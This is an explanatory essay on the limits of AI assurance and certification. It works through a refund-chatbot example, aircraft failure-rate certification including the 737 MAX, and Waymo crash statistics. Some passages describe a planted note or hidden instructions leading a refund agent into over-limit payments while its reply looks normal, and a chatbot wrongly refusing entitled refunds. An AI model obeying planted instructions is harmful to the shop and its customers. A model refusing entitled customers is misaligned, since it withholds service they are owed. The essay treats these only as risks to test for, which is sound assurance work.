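# What an Assessment of an AI System Can Certify or Predict, and What AI Assurance Can Responsibly Claim

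## What an assessment, an assurance claim and a certificate each say

An assessment of an AI system is an organised examination that produces findings about it. Assessors may run tests, read documents, inspect the system in use or interview the people who built it. AI assurance is the wider practice of giving others (customers, regulators, the public) justified confidence in a stated claim about the system, and assessments supply most of the evidence for it. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the word assurance comes from accountancy and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. Related terms include audit, conformity assessment, certification and accreditation. None of these terms means that experts have checked a system and found it safe, although people outside the field often use them that way.

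Assessors examine one version of a system, on a finite number of cases, under particular conditions, at one time. Readers of their findings mostly want to know about other cases, ordinary use and the months ahead. In a hypothetical example, an online shop's support chatbot answers questions and can pay refunds, but the shop forbids refunds above £100 unless a manager approves them. A tester draws 300 chats at random from the 100,000 that the chatbot handled in October, compares each with the payment records, and finds no forbidden refunds.

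### The terms

Most of the definitions in the table follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) or *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The first is the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for testing and certification. The second is a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers.

| Term | Meaning | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Any organised examination of a system that yields findings | Reading the 300 chats, or interviewing the team that wrote the refund rules |
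| Evaluation | Measuring or analysing some property of the system | Counting forbidden refunds in the 300 chats |
| Audit | Examining claims or practices against criteria fixed beforehand, usually with access to non-public information | Comparing the shop's internal logs and approvals with its written refund policy |
| Conformity assessment | The procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements | Checking the chatbot against each clause of a published standard |
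| Certification | A formal statement by an independent body that something meets criteria fixed beforehand | A certificate that names the chatbot, the standard and the date |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial | A national body's approval of the firm that issued the certificate |

Usage of these terms varies. In accreditation work, ISO and IEC call an audit an "assessment". They reserve "certification" for a third party, someone independent of the supplier who has no interest in the product as a user. If a shop states that its own chatbot meets a standard, that is a declaration, even if the shop hires an outside consultant who works under its control. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so a company that advertises "ISO certification" holds a certificate from another body, which may or may not be accredited.

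An assessment can examine a product, a process, a person or a whole organisation. A certificate for the shop's management procedures covers the chatbot only to the extent that the requirements for those procedures apply to it.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Assurance has a stricter meaning in engineering than in everyday use. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold, so assurance always requires a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within limits, and it specifies the uncertainty, the period and the conditions. "The chatbot is safe" does not meet this definition, but "In October, fewer than one in a hundred of this chatbot's customer chats led to a forbidden refund, with 95% confidence" comes much closer.

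An assurance case is a document in which an organisation sets out why others should believe a claim. It has three parts: the claim, the evidence and the argument. The evidence here is the 300 chats and the payment records. In the argument, the organisation explains why the evidence supports the claim and states its assumptions, which here are that the tester drew the chats at random, the payment records are complete and the shop did not alter the chatbot halfway through October. If any of these assumptions is false, the argument is unsound, even if its logic is valid. An assurance case is usually called a safety case when the claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

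People tend to inspect the claim and the evidence but skip the argument. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, such as that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools and memory, weaken all eight assumptions. An agent that accumulates memory changes from week to week even if nobody modifies it. Testers can therefore complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

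Richard and colleagues also separate testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which applies judgement to the data, and both from the decision to put a system into service. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for assessing AI systems, not yet validated in practice, that also keeps separate records of the test result, the status of the claim and the deployment decision. For the shop, the test result is zero in 300. It takes judgement to decide whether that result supports the claim about October. Letting the chatbot go on paying refunds is a business decision that also depends on what a wrong refund costs and what the alternative would be.

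### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides assurance into two types. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and includes certification, formal verification and business audits. Risk assurance examines open questions about how a system works and what harm it might do, using methods such as impact assessments and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Compliance assurance needs independent third parties, but an organisation can do risk assurance itself or use third parties for their expertise.

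The shop's refund policy is a kind of standard, so checking the 300 chats against it is compliance assurance. A risk assessor would ask what could go wrong once a chatbot can move money. A fraudster might hide instructions in a message, or the chatbot might refuse customers who are entitled to a refund. A count of forbidden refunds might not show either problem. CDEI complained that people used "audit" loosely for both kinds of assurance, and then expected a compliance check to answer questions that need open-ended judgement.

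The UK government's 2024 guidance defines assurance largely in terms of compliance with standards: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Under the engineers' definition, by contrast, anyone can give assurance about a well-formed claim, whether or not a standard exists. The engineers' definition seems more useful for AI, since many of the claims people care about have no agreed standard. Insisting on standards is still useful, because an assessor who must fix the criteria before seeing the result cannot quietly adjust them afterwards.

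### Five statements from one test

People might draw any of these statements from the shop's test, roughly in order of strength:

1. The tester found no forbidden refund in 300 sampled chats.
2. Fewer than 1% of similar chats lead to a forbidden refund.
3. The chatbot conforms to a standard for customer-service AI.
4. The chatbot is safe.
5. The chatbot will behave well next year.

The bare observation is the safest claim, but even it depends on where the tester looked. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, a planted note leads a refund agent to request a payment over the limit, while its reply to the customer looks fine. A tester who graded only the replies would have recorded a pass. The shop's tester checked the payment records, which makes the finding stronger.

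The tester can infer a failure rate from the observation only if the chats were sampled randomly and are independent of one another. Under those conditions, zero failures in 300 trials put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate just under 1%. (The method used to calculate such a bound gives a limit at or above the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.) The true rate may well be zero, but the result is also compatible with a rate that would produce several hundred forbidden refunds in a month of 100,000 chats. "Similar" here means similar to October's chats, whereas if the tester had made up the 300 chats, it would mean similar to the made-up ones.

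To claim conformity is to claim that a system meets the requirements in a particular document, so the evidence needed depends on those requirements. A standard might require only a written refund policy and a named person in charge, which would make the 300 chats irrelevant. Or it might set a maximum failure rate. Srivastava's rule for such cases is to fix the threshold before the test and to count the claim as supported only if the upper bound on the failure rate is at or below it. By that rule, 300 clean chats support a threshold of 1% but leave a threshold of 0.1% unresolved. The tester would need 2,995 clean chats to support the lower threshold.

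The claim "the chatbot is safe" also covers every harm that the tester did not count. The chatbot might reveal one customer's address to another, or invent a warranty. It might also do harm while working exactly as the shop intends, if the refund policy treats some customers unfairly. Srivastava distinguishes such harm from harm caused by failure because evidence that a system follows its rules does not show whether the rules are good.

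The statement about next year also depends on the assumption that the model, the shop's instructions to it, its customers and the fraudsters will stay the same or change only in ways that do not matter. The October test contains no data on this.

### Four inferences

Any claim that goes beyond what was observed relies on one or more of four inferences. The most modest extends results from tested inputs to untested inputs of the same kind, such as from the 300 tested chats to the other 99,700 in October. Sampling theory addresses this inference and gives a definite answer when the sample is random.

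Another inference goes from test conditions to actual use. October's chats were real, so the shop has good grounds for this inference, but most AI tests take place before release, in an artificial setting with artificial users. Researchers use the term external validity for whether findings carry over to other contexts. A separate inference goes from measured properties to unmeasured ones, as when someone takes "no forbidden refunds" to mean "follows company policy". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses two terms that apply to this second inference. Construct validity is whether an evaluation measures the property it is meant to measure, and content validity is whether it covers all the relevant aspects of that property. A refund count might measure refunds perfectly and still cover only a small part of company policy.

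The last inference is from the assessed version of a system to later versions. A well-designed randomised trial can establish that access to an AI system caused a difference in results, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this does not by itself justify conclusions about other populations, tasks, organisations or versions of the system.

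Assessors have a ready formula only for extending a result to untested inputs of the same kind. To extend it to live use, unmeasured properties or later versions, they have to argue from knowledge of the system or collect more evidence. A narrow confidence interval does not help here, because it describes uncertainty only about the sampled population. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose main example is automated driving, therefore recommends asking, for any score, which claim it supports, under which conditions and on which assumptions.

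### How a true certificate can mislead

Suppose an independent body certifies the shop's chatbot in November against a standard that allows forbidden refunds in at most 1% of chats. In January the supplier replaces the underlying model, and forbidden refunds start to appear every day. The certificate is still accurate about November, but customers and managers also read it as a prediction of how the chatbot would behave later, and that prediction was wrong.

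This can happen even if the supplier changes nothing. If the true rate was 0.5% all along, the chatbot met the standard and still paid about 500 forbidden refunds a month, which would surprise anyone who thought the certificate meant there would be none. A certificate about refunds is also unaffected if the chatbot leaks addresses. ISO/IEC say that a statement of conformity is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. They also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, a much weaker finding.

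In financial auditing, the "expectations gap" is the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies the term to AI. Careful wording helps a little. The model opinion in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) opens with the qualifier "based on the information provided to us", and one of its four possible ratings means that the assessors did not get enough access to judge. But a reader who sees only the rating will miss the qualifier.

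A more substantial remedy is surveillance, in which certifiers repeat the conformity assessment at intervals and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer passes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that AI certificates carry an explicit validity period and lapse or go to review when their validity conditions, the assumptions and circumstances they depend on, no longer hold. The US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly says in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that responsibility for proving claims should continue throughout a system's life.

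Certificates can still be useful for prediction. A buyer may reasonably expect more of a certified chatbot if certified chatbots have done better than uncertified ones in the past, but someone has to produce the record showing that they have.

### The configured system

"The chatbot" is not a clear description of what the tester examined. Srivastava defines a configured system as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting, and argues that this is the right thing to assess because it is what people decide to deploy.

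Two shops might use the same model. At the first, a payment service rejects any unapproved refund above £100 that the model requests. At the second, the model's requests go through unchecked. A clean record at the first shop shows very little about the second, and an assessment of the model alone would miss the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an abstraction error to judge a whole system from one part of it.

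In Srivastava's invented refund example, testers plant misleading notes in 20 scenarios, and in three of them the agent requests a refund over the limit. The testers then force 25 such requests. None leads to a payment, but with only 25 requests, the upper bound on the payment rate is 13.7%, above the 10% threshold set in advance. The developers add an independent authorisation service, and reviewers from outside the team force 60 requests. None leads to a payment, and the upper bound falls to 6%. The model is as easy to fool as before, so the improvement comes from the new service and the larger test of it.

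One practical objection is that a shop may edit its chatbot's prompt every week, and if each edit voided the evidence, no finding would stay valid for a month. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the components it depends on, so that a small change of wording leaves it valid while a major change of model invalidates the refund tests. The scheme does not yet account for many small edits that add up to a large change. A separate problem is that developers of general-purpose models cannot test every configuration their customers will build. *Frontier AI Auditing* still focuses on developers, because improving safety at the developer benefits many products at once, but it also calls for further assessments where the systems are deployed.

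The shop's task is easier because its tester can record the model build, instructions, payment limit and approval step that were in place in October. Anyone who later wants to rely on the 300 chats can then check whether any of these have changed.

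## Aircraft certification: failure rates too low to test

The tester in the refund example needed 2,995 clean chats to support a failure rate of one in a thousand. Aviation regulators require far lower rates. In the United States, a manufacturer has to show that a "catastrophic" failure condition (one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft) is "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines this as a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less. The limit is about one in ten million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill or badly injure a few people, and about one in 100,000 for a "major" one.

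The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one in ten million hours for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally, which allowed each one in a billion hours. The target is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that a system that just meets it still has about one chance in ten of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many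 such systems.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failure in n trials can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. By the usual convention "very unlikely" means 5% or less, so the tester rejects p with 95% confidence when

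(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Conversely, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which is why 300 chats without a failure gave a bound just under 1%.

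For p = 0.1, the exact formula gives 28.4, so the tester needs 29 trials. For p = 0.001, it gives 2,995, as in the refund example. For one in a billion per hour, counting each hour as a trial, it gives about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous running without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If the developers then change the software to remove the fault, the count strictly speaking has to start again, because the earlier hours were run on a different version.

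The formula applies to any unit of use, including miles driven by cars. It assumes that the trials resemble real use, that p stays constant, and that the tester notices every failure.

### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examines ways a manufacturer might avoid such a wait. The simplest is to test many copies at once. The paper's target is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour and corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and the cost of these systems rarely allowed more than ten.

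Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that developers can now simulate very long tests on emulators. But a billion simulated hours are weak evidence if the simulator omits something that happens in flight, or if the program that judges the outputs misses some of the wrong ones.

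Another approach is to extrapolate from debugging. The failure rate drops as programmers find and remove faults, and a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the drop and extends it to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The waits are this long because frequent faults are found early, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly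 5,000 years of running.

The most promising shortcut comes from hardware, where engineers build very reliable systems out of fairly reliable parts by duplicating them. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, then take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose three versions each fail on one execution in a million, independently of one another. Two of them then fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. A tester could measure the one-in-a-million rates in a reasonable time. Without independence, though, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%, by Butler and Finelli's calculation.

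The evidence is against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If one team's version fails on an input, the input is likely to be hard, and the next team probably got it wrong too. *Modelling software design diversity*, a research review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found that several versions are still better than one, but it is difficult to say how much better.

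Measuring joint failures directly would take as long as the original test, because a system that fails less than once in a billion hours must have joint failures at least that rare. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and pairs fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely produce no joint failures, and a tester who took this as proof of independence would rate the system about 300 times more reliable than it is. Experiments of feasible length can therefore refute independence, but they cannot establish it at the failure rates required for aircraft.

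### What a failure-free record predicts

Most buyers care less about an upper bound than about how long the system is likely to go on working, and Littlewood and Strigini answered that question with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. They described the starting belief by two numbers, a and b. After t hours without a failure, the probability of at least s more is

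((b + t) / (b + t + s))^a.

For an observer who starts with almost no prior knowledge, this reduces to t / (t + s). When s equals t, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Its chance of running another 10,000 is only one in eleven. To get even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without a failure.

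Aircraft certifiers know something about a system before they test it, and a different starting belief would give a different answer. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the details are open to argument, but the gap between what testing can show and what certification requires is several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and is willing to test it for a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that the observer must already have roughly that confidence before it begins.

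A manufacturer's track record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a development method has produced n products that all met their targets, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, this is 90%, so the ninth aircraft system still has a one in ten chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that somebody knows the first eight met a target that nobody could test, and that the ninth resembles them, although there is no accepted measure of similarity between pieces of software. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but not by enough to reach one in a billion.

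In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that the failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject other writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They also argue that the reviews and proofs done in careful development provide little evidence of whether software fails once in a million hours or once in a billion, but do provide evidence of whether it contains any relevant fault at all. They call the probability that it contains none the "probability of perfection". If that probability is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing through a fault of its own, however long it runs. No test of feasible length could support that claim. But a figure such as 99% is hard to justify, because the industry has collected little data on how often careful development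 produces faultless software.

### How regulators certify aircraft anyway

The FAA acknowledges in its guidance that exhaustive testing of complex systems is impractical or impossible, and it relies on several other kinds of evidence. For software, the main one is development assurance. Developers write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. They do this more rigorously when an error would have worse consequences. The industry standard DO-178 sets out the details.

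An early edition of that standard set no numerical failure rate for software because, it said, the available methods of estimating one did not deserve enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that regulators require a very low failure probability but, since nobody can prove it, certify software by some other, insufficient method. Defenders of the standard accept the same mathematics but conclude that it makes no sense to demand a number nobody can demonstrate. They have a point, but without that number, a record of good practice is evidence about how people built the software, not about how often it fails, which is what passengers care about.

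Regulators rely heavily on fail-safe design for the aircraft as a whole. The manufacturer must assume that any single component will fail on any given flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Manufacturers therefore install backup systems, physically separate them, and include warnings for the crew when something stops working.

Engineers then calculate whether the design meets the one-in-a-billion target. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if the main system fails after its backup has already failed unnoticed. If inspections keep the chance of a failed backup to one in a thousand, and the main system fails once in a million hours, the combination occurs about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure how often each failure occurs separately. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent, so the manufacturer also has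 to look for common causes, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error that affects both systems. The FAA does not treat the calculated figure as sufficient on its own, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The inspections in this example are part of the safety argument and must continue after certification. The manufacturer has to list such tasks among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. When an accident or a defect reveals a new danger, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to modify the aircraft or change how crews operate it. A manufacturer can also use the service history of a comparable system on an earlier aircraft as evidence for certification, if it shows that the comparison is valid.

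The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, put the worldwide rate over five years at one fatal airliner crash per two and a half to three million flights. This rate is strong evidence for the practice as a whole, including the pilots, the mechanics and the corrections made after earlier accidents, but much weaker evidence about a new function on the day it enters service.

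### What formal proof adds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. A proof that a program has a precisely stated property covers every input, including those no tester would think to try.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit on checking whether a program will ever perform a forbidden operation. Testing a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but a clean run of any length doesn't show that the next step will be safe. No mechanical checking procedure can clear all the safe programs without also clearing some unsafe ones. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds one. Clearing that program would amount to proving the conjecture. With a time limit, the question can be answered for every program,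 but in the worst case a checker that is always right has to do about as much work as running the program for the whole period.

This result is about worst cases. It gives no probability of harm, and it does not prevent engineers from proving that a particular program is safe. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

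A proof that software meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a specification requires a program to push an aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor reports too steep an angle. A flawless proof would show that the program does so, even when the sensor is broken. Bridge builders can allow for errors in their descriptions by making the structure stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no obvious equivalent.

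### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft that dated from 1967. The size and position of its engines changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS was conventional software in the flight control computer. It pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

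Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. A control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so the software needed the authority to move the stabiliser further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

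The safety analysis classed a failure of MCAS as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. The classification mattered because the rule that no single failure may be the cause applies only to catastrophic conditions, and the review team found that a single failure could activate MCAS when it was not needed. A hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than one in ten million. The analysis met that limit partly by assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of flight conditions, so the system itself had to meet a limit of only about one in 10,000. The review team objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and that using it this way was not standard practice.

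The analysis also relied on pilots to correct a malfunction, and Boeing assumed that they would need one second to recognise it and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to correct. But the four seconds came from guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and deliberately wait before they respond. The review team found no study that supported the figure for ordinary flights. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected, and in FAA studies private pilots sometimes took minutes. A pilot who needed eight seconds would face more than two degrees of movement, and winding the stabiliser back by hand takes more force the further it is out of position.

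Pilots also had little chance of recognising what was happening. The draft operating manual contained information about MCAS, but this was removed during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function either.

Boeing never described the extension of MCAS to low speeds in the preliminary safety assessment, and it did not consistently update the later assessments or re-examine their assumptions as MCAS changed. The information the FAA received was scattered across many documents, most of them revisions of documents for the previous 737, and none of them evaluated MCAS as one complete function. The FAA had also delegated much of the work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, which an FAA office of 45 supervised. The FAA at first kept the safety documents that covered MCAS for its own review but later delegated those as well.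 The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual telling crews how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the nose down in each case because of readings from a single faulty sensor. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States three days after the second crash. It had begun correcting the certified aircraft within days of the first, but that correction still depended on pilots reacting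 correctly and in time.

Indonesia's investigators concluded that the approval of MCAS had rested on incorrect assumptions, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). Their final report listed nine contributing factors, including poor pilot training, as DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that Boeing's part would not have led to the disaster without the other factors. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined the certification and not the accidents, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft. It also found that the rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects. The team's chair wrote to the FAA that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

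### Accidents from interactions

A sensor failed on the 737 MAX, but aircraft designers expect sensors to fail, and that alone should not bring down an airliner. The official findings about MCAS concern its design and the assumptions behind it, not a programming error. The software was doing its job when it responded to a high sensor reading by lowering the nose. A pilot who takes ten seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar emergency is behaving much as the studies would predict. The danger came from the combination of these elements, so an assessor who checked each one against its own requirements could have passed most of them.

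Combinations of components are hard to assess because there are so many. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these are harmless, and engineers use their knowledge of the design to decide which to examine. They can choose wrongly when a familiar part acquires a new use. On the 737 MAX, MCAS moved the stabiliser to change how heavy the control column felt, a use the regulations did not address. The review team thought a dedicated study of this use would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

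The problem with Butler and Finelli's redundant programs also arises when an analyst treats the pilot as a backup for MCAS. The analyst cannot simply multiply the chance of a malfunction by the chance of a slow response, because the two are not independent. One failure can trigger several alarms at once, and the confusion makes a slow response more likely. The review team questioned whether certification took enough account of this effect. Its main recommendation on changed aircraft was to evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole system, including the flight and maintenance crews.

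The rules now reflect some of this. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. Specialists may have to confirm this in a simulator or in flight. The FAA still does not ask for the probability of crew error, because it does not consider such an estimate feasible.

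## Driverless cars: what a long driving record shows

Road safety sets a much easier target than aircraft certification. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show that they were no worse than human drivers. By June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles, so there is now a real record of about that length to compare with the forecast.

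### How many miles a test would take

Kalra and Paddock began with the zero-failure bound from the previous section and counted each mile as a trial. For 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year. They would need to drive for twelve and a half years without a death.

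Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If h is the human death rate and r is the cars' true rate, the distance is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))².

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For cars that are 20% safer, r is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is 11.3 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 518 years. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to about 5 billion miles, but then the study has only an even chance of detecting the difference. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements take many more miles to prove than large ones, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

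Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match human drivers, and showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

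### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, regularly publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. They cover "rider-only" miles, driven with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports the percentage reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, and the crash counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

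| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They include crashes in which another driver was at fault. For the human figures, Waymo's researchers combined police crash records with estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes.

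Some of these choices substantially change the comparison. A typical crash involves nearly two vehicles, so Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the lower human figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate, which favours Waymo. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. They made no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

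The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would require good data on how far they drive, which nobody has.

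Researchers outside Waymo have found similar results. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed about 50 million Waymo miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes when all severities were counted, though in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and its results are in the same direction.

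That paper also cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million rider-only miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Those miles are less than 3% of the present total. For crashes this frequent, the early figure predicted the later one almost exactly, even though Waymo changed its software, entered new cities and refined its benchmark in the meantime.

The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, but for rear-end crashes the figures were 88 and 169. Most of the rear-end crashes may be beyond the cars' control. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo contributed to a crash, it had usually been too cautious or had stopped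 in a bad place.

### Serious injuries and deaths

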